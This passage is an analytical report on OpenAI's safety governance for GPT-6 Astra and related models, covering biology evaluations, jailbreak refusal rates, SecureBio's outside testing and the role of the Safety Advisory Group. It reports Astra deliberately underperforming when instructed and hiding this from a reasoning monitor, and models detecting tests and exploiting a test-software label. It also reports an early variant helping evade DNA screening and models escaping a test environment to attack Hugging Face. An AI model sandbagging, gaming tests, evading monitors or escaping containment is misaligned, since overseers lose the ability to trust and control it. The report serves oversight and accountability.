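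Other results for Astra give more reason for concern. SecureBio found that Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of published performance when rebuilding biological AI tools from scientific papers, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two Astra versions it tested were also the first models to produce usable protein designs within the design task's time and computing limits. These tasks involve choosing tools, writing code and recovering from errors over a long stretch of work, so they may reveal progress that a prediction test would not.

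The four tests also cover only part of the definition of Critical, because they concern design and do not measure whether a model could complete a whole production cycle on its own. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 specialists, which helped it define five obstacles to a Critical threat: having new ideas, designing something new, getting help in the laboratory, organizing the operation and automating the laboratory work.

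OpenAI began to measure more of these in November. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests. In the first, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. In the second, it invents methods for computational biology, which OpenAI grades separately for accuracy and novelty. The third, from the company Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own with harmless organisms.

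OpenAI's thresholds for Critical are tentative too. OpenAI set the current four through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that choosing a threshold "is difficult" for three of them. It also retired two older tests, whose past thresholds the Astra card gives as 30% and 90%, although OpenAI had used 50% and 80% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June. Astra was far below all of these figures, so the difference did not affect the outcome.

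Astra scored zero, worse than random guessing, on the protein-binding test, one of the two that OpenAI retired. The score probably reflects the test's format more than the model's ability in biology, because OpenAI had not told the model that only one protein in each group was correct. Some earlier versions had worked this out from a label left in the test software, which is one reason OpenAI dropped the test.

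A finding that a model is below Critical also assumes that the model tried its best on the tests. OpenAI checked whether Astra could sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on a set of questions about dangerous subjects. When told to, it lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

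These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, but they are no evidence that it held back on the biology tests, where the helpful-only version scored about the same as the ordinary one. Still, sandbagging is a bigger problem for a finding of "not Critical" than for one of High, because low scores are the main evidence for "not Critical". Mowshowitz raised this worry about GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested. He reported slightly lower scores on the High tests and small net progress on the Critical ones. He doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserved the Critical label in biology but was "not so confident that they don't".

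### Better refusals, in a case built around cybersecurity

OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra is essentially the one it made for ChatGPT agent. The argument still relies on an attacker needing repeated help, and OpenAI claims that refusals, blocks and bans together create "meaningful friction".

The largest improvement was in the model's own resistance to attack. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of biological jailbreak prompts, written by AI attackers that had targeted its earlier models, and ran them without the monitors. Astra refused 98.2% of the most severe biological requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. The comparison is unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol, because the prompts were designed to beat models like it. It is still useful because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so Astra's resistance extended beyond familiar attacks. An attacker who studied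 Astra itself would presumably succeed more often.

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much OpenAI had been relying on its monitors. OpenAI treated that model as High in biology, yet an automated attacker could find prompts that got past the model's own refusals about nine times in ten. GPT-6 Sol and Luna fall between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, at 81.3% and 73.0%. OpenAI found the safeguards sufficient for both of them and for Astra. Luna failed this test 15 times as often as Astra, so SAG evidently does not require a High model to match OpenAI's best refusals. That is defensible if the monitors are strong. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make them less likely to fail on the same request. This addresses a weakness in the 2025 safeguards, but OpenAI does not report how often they fail together.

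SecureBio's test of the protected system gave worse results. SecureBio sent Astra a mix of harmless requests and requests it thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of the second group, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. About one hazardous request in six therefore got a substantive answer. SecureBio has noted that such answers vary a lot in how risky they are, and its standard for refusal may be stricter than OpenAI's policy. In OpenAI's own refusal test, the safe response rate was 0.998 for severe requests and 0.970 for dual-use ones. The gap suggests that OpenAI and SecureBio disagree about which requests a model should refuse, and a test built around OpenAI's policy cannot reveal a mistake in that policy.

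Cybersecurity shaped the review of Astra more than biology did. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, encrypted and locked down the model's weights, and expanded testing of its safeguards. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating before the launch.

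Some of this work also made Astra safer in biology, where stolen weights are a danger too. The two fields share a monitoring system, and much of the new training against jailbreaks covered both.

The drawback is that it is harder to tell how thoroughly OpenAI tested the biological safeguards. Part of its automated red teaming used about 200,000 GPU hours, but OpenAI does not say how many of them went to biology. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI describes a scoring method for that exercise that uses a cybersecurity benchmark, and gives no biological equivalent. For GPT-5, by contrast, it published how many hours biologists spent attacking the API and how many useful answers they got. The Astra card also has no section on residual risk like those in the cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

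### What SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra ten and a half weeks after GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually exact account of an outside review:

- 26 October: SecureBio received access to the model.
- 30 October: it gave OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- 6 November: OpenAI supplied updated versions that were candidates for launch.
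- 13 November: SecureBio delivered its final report.
- 17 November: OpenAI released the model.

SecureBio chose its own methods, and OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. SecureBio found no large improvement in biology. An early variant answered about 61% of the questions correctly on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology. Because capability had changed so little, SAG's main question should have been whether the safeguards still worked.

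SecureBio examined this by testing whether an AI agent will help someone get around DNA synthesis screening, and how well. Companies that make DNA to order use this screening to avoid supplying dangerous sequences. The version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. SecureBio then compared how often different versions refused to help.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
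|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Early variant, biological classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant, biological classifiers off | 100% |
| Three versions with full production safeguards | 100% |

The second row was surprising because the early GPT-6.2 variant refused almost none of these requests. Earlier models that SecureBio had tested before release, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them, even with the classifiers off. The GPT-6.2 variant sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping. This lowers the immediate risk, but SecureBio pointed out that a user could apply the same advice to something harmful.

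An ordinary user would not have noticed the difference between the two variants in SecureBio's tests, because the classifiers blocked every request. The share of requests that produce a harmful answer is the share the model is willing to answer multiplied by the share of those answers that get past the classifiers. The early variant was willing to answer 97.9% of requests, while the updated one answered none. If an attacker got half of the answers past the classifiers, the early variant would give harmful help on about 49% of requests and the updated one on none, unless the same attack also broke the model's refusals.

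A test of the finished product alone would therefore have given both variants a perfect score. SecureBio found the difference because OpenAI let it switch off one layer and examine the other. OpenAI had given the UK AI Security Institute similar access in 2025. Such access matters more as OpenAI adds layers, because a strong outer layer can hide the failure of an inner one until someone defeats the outer one.

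As SecureBio noted, OpenAI may turn off the classifiers for customers with trusted access, who would then not need a jailbreak to avoid them. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 already runs without monitors that block answers. If OpenAI offered scientists a version of GPT-6.2 Astra on those terms, that version would depend on its own refusals, which had almost disappeared for this task in the early variant.

### How good was the repair?

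OpenAI had a new variant ready within a week of the preliminary report, and SecureBio tested it before release. This is probably the clearest public case of an outside biology tester getting OpenAI to change a model before launch. The response compares well with OpenAI's handling of GPT-5, which it launched while still patching a universal jailbreak found by the UK institute.

SecureBio does not explain how OpenAI made the repair. A week is a short time to retrain a large model in depth. OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra a second, stricter refusal setting that it can switch on for risky users, and it may have done something similar here. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusals of high-risk requests after it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance", and judged that this only partly solved the problem. The two weaknesses could have a common cause, but jailbreak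 resistance concerns users who attack the model, while the early variant helped on a benchmark where its predecessors had always refused.

The perfect score after the repair is also less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI already knew which test the model had failed. A narrow change could raise that score to 100% and still leave the model too willing to help with similar tasks. New questions on related subjects would be a better check.

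The faulty variant was an early one, and nothing suggests that OpenAI would have released it unchanged. Its own staff might have caught the problem later, but SecureBio found and reported it in only four days.

### Where SAG fits in

The dates show what OpenAI knew and when, but not what part SAG played. SAG may have insisted on the repair, or OpenAI's safety staff may have made it before SAG saw anything. SAG may also have considered the missing refusals minor. The framework would have allowed that, since OpenAI can argue that a system is robust as a whole even if one layer is weak. With full production safeguards, the early checkpoint refused every request in SecureBio's test, so on a literal reading of the framework, SAG could have found those safeguards sufficient without any repair.

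Since ChatGPT agent, OpenAI has argued that an attacker must get through several independent protections. For this task, the early variant had only one that worked before account bans came into play. By OpenAI's own argument, SAG should have asked for the repair, and the outcome is consistent with its having done so.

If SAG made its recommendation before OpenAI fixed the refusals, it judged a version of the model that the public never received. If it waited, it had at most 18 days to consider the fixed version and at most four to read SecureBio's final report.

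## What OpenAI's leadership and board did with the recommendations

SAG judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release the model. The board can reverse leadership's decision. In the biology cases that OpenAI has made public, leadership appears to have agreed with SAG every time.

### No disagreement on record

OpenAI wrote in the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 that it had treated both models as High "in accord with the SAG recommendation". It reported that SAG had found their safeguards sufficient, and it released both models. SAG found gpt-oss to be below High, and OpenAI published the weights.

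The wording for later models is less clear. OpenAI wrote that SAG "approved" the safeguards plan for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, although under version 2 of the framework SAG only recommends safeguards and leadership approves them. SAG does have the final word on some earlier questions, such as whether to approve the threat models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentioned SAG's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient, but did not say what SAG had recommended. The natural reading is that SAG supported the release.

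Neither these cards nor OpenAI's posts about Astra and the framework describe leadership rejecting a SAG recommendation, delaying a release because of one, or adding conditions of its own. They also describe no intervention by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee's one recorded contribution on biology was a review of OpenAI's general approach before June 2025. OpenAI had not yet treated any model as High, so the committee was reviewing a plan rather than evidence about a particular release.

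OpenAI publishes summaries of SAG's recommendations, not the recommendations themselves, so its publications are weak evidence that no disagreement has occurred. The Wall Street Journal reportedly found that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the fall of 2025. If so, it is unclear whether SAG recommended the change or leadership made it alone.

### Two ways to read the agreement

Leadership may agree with SAG because it follows the group's advice, or because SAG has never recommended anything that leadership did not already want to do. It is hard to tell which from system cards, because OpenAI normally publishes a card only when it releases a model.

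| What SAG recommends | What leadership does | What the public would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model | Releases it | A card reporting that SAG found the safeguards sufficient |
| Release the model | Holds it back | No card |
| Test further or add safeguards | Waits until SAG is satisfied | A later release, with a card reporting that SAG found the safeguards sufficient |
| Test further or add safeguards | Releases the model anyway | A card in which OpenAI chooses how to describe the disagreement |

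If SAG delayed a model for a month and made OpenAI rebuild a monitor, the resulting card could read much like the card for a model that SAG approved in an afternoon. The cards would therefore not show SAG's influence in the cases where it was greatest.

The number of cases is also small. OpenAI's clearest public findings that biological safeguards were sufficient cover five releases: ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna together. If leadership and SAG had an independent 30% chance of disagreeing on each release, they would still agree on all five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Five agreements would therefore not rule out fairly frequent disagreement, even if OpenAI published every case.

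Open disagreement may also be rare because people anticipate each other's decisions. Engineers who know what SAG will ask for can build it in advance, leaving SAG nothing to object to, which would be a sign of SAG's influence. But SAG's members may also anticipate the decisions of leadership, which appointed them and decides each year whether to reappoint them. A member who expects leadership to refuse a three-month delay might ask for two weeks or not ask for a delay at all.

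Better evidence would come from internal records:

- the first Safeguards Report for each model, alongside the version SAG accepted;
- how often SAG asked for more testing or found safeguards insufficient, and how the release date then changed;
- whether SAG's members disagreed and left the chair to settle the matter;
- leadership's reasons whenever it departed from the advice.

OpenAI should already have much of this, since version 2 commits it to documenting SAG's decisions and reasoning. The 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* also commits OpenAI to writing down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. For a biology release, one such condition might be a jailbreak that goes unfixed for longer than the company had assumed. SAG's recommendations are supposed to inform this written justification.

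These records could also show whether SAG insisted on the repair to GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. If it did, that would be the best example so far of the group changing a biology release. Even a yearly count of the plans SAG sent back would be informative, and an attacker could learn almost nothing from it.

### The time OpenAI did slow down

OpenAI has publicly slowed work under the framework, but over cybersecurity rather than biology. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it was pausing some work on its Astra model, a day after concluding that the model might have reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

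Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported delays beyond the two-week pause in training. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, was still on hold. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. New monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work required.

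OpenAI restricted the eventual release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. Under version 2, SAG can recommend this kind of limit when it finds the planned safeguards insufficient.

The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's leadership will accept expensive delays for the sake of safety. It is much weaker evidence about SAG, which OpenAI did not mention in either August post. SAG may have recommended the pauses, or leadership may have ordered them before asking the group. Leadership also had its own reasons to act, because OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode doesn't show how leadership would respond if SAG objected to a biology release when there had been no public incident.

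It is also debatable whether OpenAI did all that version 2 required. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new security requirements. The partial pause is defensible because on 7 August OpenAI only suspected Critical capability and had begun to specify what Astra needed, though OpenAI itself decided what was adequate.

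In version 2, OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). By then it had announced a rewrite of the framework but was still working on it. OpenAI did not break a rule, because it had only stated an expectation. Still, leadership made its first decision at the highest risk level before the company had finished revising its general rules for such decisions.

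### The objection that SAG cannot stop anything

Under version 2, the CEO can release a High model against SAG's advice or without asking for it. The most systematic criticism of this arrangement is in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, which uses affordance analysis to examine what the framework lets or makes leadership, SAG and the board committee do. The paper sorts the framework's provisions by strength. The strongest "demand" or "refuse" something, and people can't work around them. Weaker provisions only request, encourage, discourage or allow something.

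In the researchers' analysis, the framework allows leadership to reject SAG's recommendations and to skip risk evaluations altogether. They classify the evaluations as only requested, because leadership decides who does them and with what resources, and they classify board oversight the same way. The only refusal they found is that the framework gives SAG no power to block leadership's decisions.

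The researchers' description of the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file" applies to every voluntary company policy. By this standard, no AI developer's policy could require anything of the person who runs the company, so the result is not evidence that OpenAI's policy is worse than its rivals'.

The findings about who holds power are more persuasive. The CEO or a delegate appoints SAG, funds the work it reviews and then decides whether to take its advice. SAG also recommends changes to the framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them. A CEO could therefore change an inconvenient rule instead of breaking it.

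The wording of the current standard makes this problem worse. When version 2 came out, Fortune (2025) reported that the old "medium" limit had been removed. Under that limit, an outsider could have recognized a breach from the published risk score. Now leadership could disagree with SAG about whether the safeguards are sufficient and still honestly believe it had followed the framework.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework* also questions whether the board could restrain a determined CEO. It notes that the directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and he returned within days. This is fair evidence that a board's formal power can be hard to use against a CEO whom staff and investors support. The paper also claims that Altman co-leads the Safety and Security Committee, but this is less reliable. Its source is OpenAI's 2024 notice of the committee's founding, which does not show who led the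 committee when the paper appeared in September 2025.

### The case for leaving the decision with one person

There are good reasons for SAG to be advisory. If the CEO makes the decision, everyone knows who is responsible for a bad one, whereas committee members can each blame the others. The CEO also controls the money and staff needed to carry out SAG's recommendations. Version 2 of the framework makes leadership responsible for providing the resources to implement it, including for extra work on safeguards where necessary.

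A veto might also change less than critics hope. SAG's chair makes the group's final decisions, and leadership appoints the chair. A veto would therefore move the final decision from the CEO to someone the CEO chose and could replace. For a veto to matter, SAG's members would need protection from dismissal or an appointment process that leadership did not control. Either change would make SAG more like an internal regulator than an advisory group of company leaders.

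OpenAI has checks on the CEO. The board can reverse a decision, which is a stronger power than SAG could have. But the directors can use it only if they learn about the problem, and version 2 does not require leadership to tell the committee when it rejects SAG's advice.

The board would also have to act in time. It could order OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 after release, and switching off access would end most of the danger. For an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, the board's power to reverse a decision is useful only before the weights are published.

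Employees provide another check, since any of them can raise concerns about violations of the framework or how OpenAI carries it out. OpenAI promises to track these reports, investigate them appropriately and take corrective action when it substantiates them. This procedure is better suited to hidden test results or skipped reviews than to an override of SAG. Version 2 allows leadership to reject the group's advice, so an investigator could confirm an override and still find nothing to correct.

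Staff can also ask for a summary of SAG's recommendation, so leadership would have difficulty overriding the group without many people in the company finding out. Current and former employees of AI companies have talked to reporters about dangerous answers from ChatGPT, and an override on biological weapons would be at least as newsworthy. The lack of any such story is modest evidence that leadership has not openly overridden SAG on biology, but it isn't evidence about quieter pressure, such as asking SAG to reconsider before it puts anything in writing.

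On balance, the defense justifies giving one person the final decision, but not letting that person reject safety advice without telling the board. OpenAI could keep its present structure and still require leadership to notify the committee and explain why before releasing any High model against SAG's recommendation. This would add almost no burden if leadership always follows the advice, and it would give the directors a chance to act if leadership ever does not.

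### What happened to the Preparedness team

SAG depends on other people to test models and write the reports it judges. OpenAI's first framework set up both SAG and a Preparedness team, according to the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, summarized the newspaper's account. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and had designed ways to contain them. OpenAI divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI reportedly called the change streamlining, and it came as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Dent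 (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, also covered the report.

OpenAI rejected this description. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added OpenAI's reply to Constantin's article on 18 August and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

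As Constantin pointed out, senior people handle each kind of risk separately in both accounts, but the accounts differ on whether the result still counts as a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture, and OpenAI has in effect answered that Jain does.

It is unclear whether this matters for biology. A specialist who works daily with the people building biological safeguards may understand those safeguards better than a separate team would, but may also find it harder to tell SAG that colleagues' work is inadequate. The old arrangement did not fully avoid this problem, since the Preparedness team both assessed risks and designed ways to contain them. It matters more whether the person who now writes the biological reports can take bad news to SAG without first getting approval from a manager whose launch depends on a favorable report. OpenAI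 has not addressed that publicly.

SAG still existed after the change, since OpenAI cited its recommendation when it released Astra in September. But neither version 2 nor the *Frontier Governance Framework* names the group's chair or members, so these documents don't show whether Jain or the research leaders sit on SAG. If they do, some members may be judging reports that they or their staff wrote. The framework's rules for SAG don't require members to step aside in that situation.

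The *Frontier Governance Framework* also mentions a Head of Preparedness, who may propose changes to it. OpenAI did not mention anyone with that title in its August reply. The post may have continued under Jain, or OpenAI may not have updated the document.

### A framework under revision

The day after the Financial Times story drew wide coverage, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It wanted to combine its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment, and intended to involve outside organizations.

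OpenAI was responding mainly to risks that arise before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Underestimating a model would be serious in biology too, because the misuse safeguards become mandatory only after SAG recognizes that a model may be High.

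The August announcement did not address the questions that matter most for SAG's biology decisions: how to define "sufficiently minimize", whether SAG should remain advisory, and whether the board must be told when leadership rejects SAG's advice. The new text could still address them, but OpenAI gave no sign that it was considering this.

OpenAI made slow public progress on the revision. On 28 September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes its current practice in containment during research, testing and monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. It is not a new version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not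 seem to have issued one by early December, which leaves the April 2025 text as the latest published statement of SAG's role.

OpenAI had promised in that text to review the framework at least once a year and update it if necessary. The first review was due by April 2026. The company may have carried it out and decided that no changes were needed, but four months later it announced a rewrite. SAG is supposed to review any proposed changes, including changes to its own powers, and make a recommendation to leadership, which will then decide whether to expand those powers.

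The *Frontier Governance Framework* has somewhat stricter rules for changes. Material updates must go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the European code. OpenAI must also publish its reasons within 30 days. But for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, and so to the same arrangement between SAG and the CEO.

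### Staff doubts in November

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

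The reported fears concerned control of the models in general and do not show that SAG had objected to a biology release, but they do make a real disagreement more likely. In 2025 SAG was judging models that might not have been High, so leadership could follow a cautious recommendation and still release the product. OpenAI would have to give up much more to follow a recommendation to withhold a far stronger model.

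Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. For biology, this would largely bypass SAG's judgment about misuse, because safeguards against malicious users are required only before outsiders get access. Unless a model reached Critical, OpenAI could use it internally indefinitely without SAG having to find those safeguards sufficient.

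## What OpenAI published about the judgments and what it withheld

Outsiders know about SAG's biology judgments mainly from system cards, which OpenAI writes itself. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI promises to release the following for major deployments: the scope of its testing, the capability results in each tracked category, its reasoning for the deployment decision, and any other context about the model that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". For a model beyond the High threshold, it also promises information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarize the results and safeguards where necessary, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety".

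The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing the Capabilities Reports, the Safeguards Reports, the measured efficacy of its safeguards, the residual risk or SAG's recommendation. In announcing version 2, OpenAI promised only to keep publishing its "Preparedness findings", as it had done since GPT-4o. The Decoder went further than the announcement when it reported at the time that OpenAI planned to release both sets of reports with each new model.

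### How the public record compares

OpenAI has kept the capability-testing part of its promise fairly well. In the ChatGPT agent system card, it covered all three tracked categories, described each biology test, and warned that its confidence intervals could be too narrow for tests with few questions. For gpt-oss, it published a full study and explained why it declined some of the outside reviewers' advice.

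OpenAI did less well at publishing "decisive" context. It never said which result led SAG to treat the agent as High three months after placing o3 below that level. It later published thresholds for individual biology tests, but not how SAG combines them.

The next table shows how much OpenAI disclosed in five cases. It covers the four things a Safeguards Report should contain, then what an outsider would want to know about the decision. "Published" means OpenAI disclosed the item itself, "summarized" means it gave an outline or selected results, and "absent" means it did not disclose the item with the release.

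| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to severe harm | Summarized | Summarized | Not required | Summarized | Summarized |
| Efficacy of safeguards | Summarized | Summarized | Not required | Absent | Summarized |
| Residual risk | Summarized | Summarized | Not required | Absent | Absent |
| Limitations of the evidence | Summarized | Summarized | Not required | Summarized | Summarized |
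| SAG's conclusion | Published | Published | Published | Published | Absent |
| SAG's own reasoning | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Disagreement within SAG | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Conditions SAG set | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Leadership's sign-off | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Published |

(OpenAI did not need a Safeguards Report for gpt-oss because SAG had found it below High.)

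OpenAI published sections on residual risk in 2025, which was more than it had promised. The GPT-Rosalind card has no such section. The card probably still satisfies the framework's wording on safeguards, because OpenAI described them, but OpenAI gave little of the reasoning it had promised for the decision.

None of the five cards gives both SAG's conclusion and leadership's decision, so readers have to infer that the two agreed.

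OpenAI did not publish SAG's reasoning for any of these judgments. The argument OpenAI makes in a card may be the one that persuaded SAG, or SAG may have reached the same conclusion for other reasons. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI wrote only that the internal report "informed SAG's finding" that the safeguards were sufficient. That sentence could describe a unanimous decision or one in which the chair overruled most of the group. OpenAI used the same sentence seven months later for a cybersecurity finding.

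### What the reason for withholding covers

OpenAI's stated reason for not publishing the full Safeguards Reports is that they contain details "not suitable for public disclosure", such as information that could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold working jailbreaks, the full list of techniques in the biological threat model, and the detailed policy that the monitors apply. OpenAI says that seeing the policy text and the monitors' written reasoning helped the UK AI Security Institute find vulnerabilities, and attackers would gain the same advantage.

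The reason applies less clearly to figures on how well the safeguards work. If OpenAI published how long it takes to ban a suspicious account, an attacker could plan around the delay. A monitor's overall miss rate would help an attacker much less, because it doesn't show which requests get through. OpenAI has published miss rates for its biology monitors, so it evidently doesn't consider all such figures dangerous to publish.

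OpenAI has been even more open about cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in that category. In its system card, OpenAI reported that red teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against one of its monitors and found six complete ones and 14 partial ones. In another 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI wrote that the red teamers' jailbreaks were "not blocking" the launch and that it would fix them.

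OpenAI did not publish such a count of unresolved weaknesses for GPT-5's biological safeguards. It has some reason to disclose less about biology, where one successful attack could kill thousands of people, but in either field a count does not show an attacker how to exploit the weaknesses.

The danger from attackers also doesn't explain why OpenAI hasn't said how many members SAG has, what their jobs are or whether they agreed, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from those details. Attackers would also learn little from knowing how much confidence SAG required. OpenAI has already disclosed a minimum catch rate for its first biology monitor, and one of 90% for the corresponding cybersecurity monitor. It could publish similar targets for its other safeguards and explain what SAG does when a safeguard misses its target.

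Withholding SAG members' names might also protect them from outside pressure, and withholding their votes may help them speak more frankly. These reasons would justify keeping names and individual votes private, but not the group's size or whether a decision was unanimous. OpenAI gives neither reason in the framework or the agent card. It does not need to, because it never promised to publish anything about SAG's deliberations.

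### Stein-Perlman on security and misalignment

Zach Stein-Perlman thought the ChatGPT agent card was about as good as equivalent work from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and better than any other AI company's. But in *ChatGPT Agent*, he identified two serious gaps, one on security controls and one on misalignment.

A model with High capability in biology needs security controls that meet a High standard. Stein-Perlman found "one vacuous paragraph" on security in the card and could not tell whether OpenAI was claiming to meet the standard. The company wrote that it had activated the "associated" safeguards, which might or might not include security. He also said the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim.

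The framework supports much of this criticism. It groups the required practices under six headings: threat modeling, layered defenses, access management, secure development and suppliers, day-to-day operations, and auditing. In the agent card, OpenAI mentioned access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and several internal security teams, but did not mention suppliers or an independent audit. The standard calls for outside auditors to validate the controls regularly and for OpenAI to periodically publish a summary of the main findings.

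OpenAI reused the passage almost unchanged in the security section of the later GPT-5.3-Codex card. That section still refers to protecting the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", which suggests that OpenAI copied it without much review. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is more informative. It lists encryption of unreleased weights, approval by several people for access, and outside assessments, including certification under ISO 27001, a general information security standard. This is better evidence of good practice, but a general certificate does not show that the weights would be safe from a well-funded thief. The framework also does not state that OpenAI meets its own High standard.

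Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI "didn't say anything" about misalignment. The company had tested earlier models for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals of their own, but apparently not the agent. He also found the card least detailed on misaligned models and stolen weights, which worried him more than people misusing a hosted model.

### Did a High model in biology need a misalignment report?

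Whether this silence broke a promise depends on how one reads two tables in the framework. The table of tracked categories lists safeguards against misalignment only for High capability in cybersecurity, and only for large-scale internal use, as Stein-Perlman had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

The other table covers research categories, which are abilities that OpenAI is still learning to measure or that do not cause severe harm directly. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The response OpenAI lists for it is to "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" if a model is High or Critical "in any of the Tracked Categories".

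Read literally, this means that ChatGPT agent and every later model treated as High in biology needed such a report. The requirement could also be read more narrowly, as applying only if the model also has long-range autonomy. The narrower reading fits the rest of the table better, because the column is headed "Potential response" and most of its other entries make sense only after OpenAI has found the ability in question. For example, if a model can undermine its safeguards, they must withstand "the discovered capability". But the line on autonomy contains no such condition, so the literal reading is defensible.

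Under the literal reading, OpenAI would not necessarily have had to do much. It would have needed a misalignment report but no particular safeguard, and the framework accepts a "lack of autonomous capability" as one way to argue that a model is safe. OpenAI could have made that argument briefly for ChatGPT agent if it had suitable tests of long-range autonomy, but it reported no such tests. It may also have written such a report and kept it internal, since the framework does not require publication.

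### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the framework lists for models with High cyber capability. The group also alleged that the release broke a new California law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

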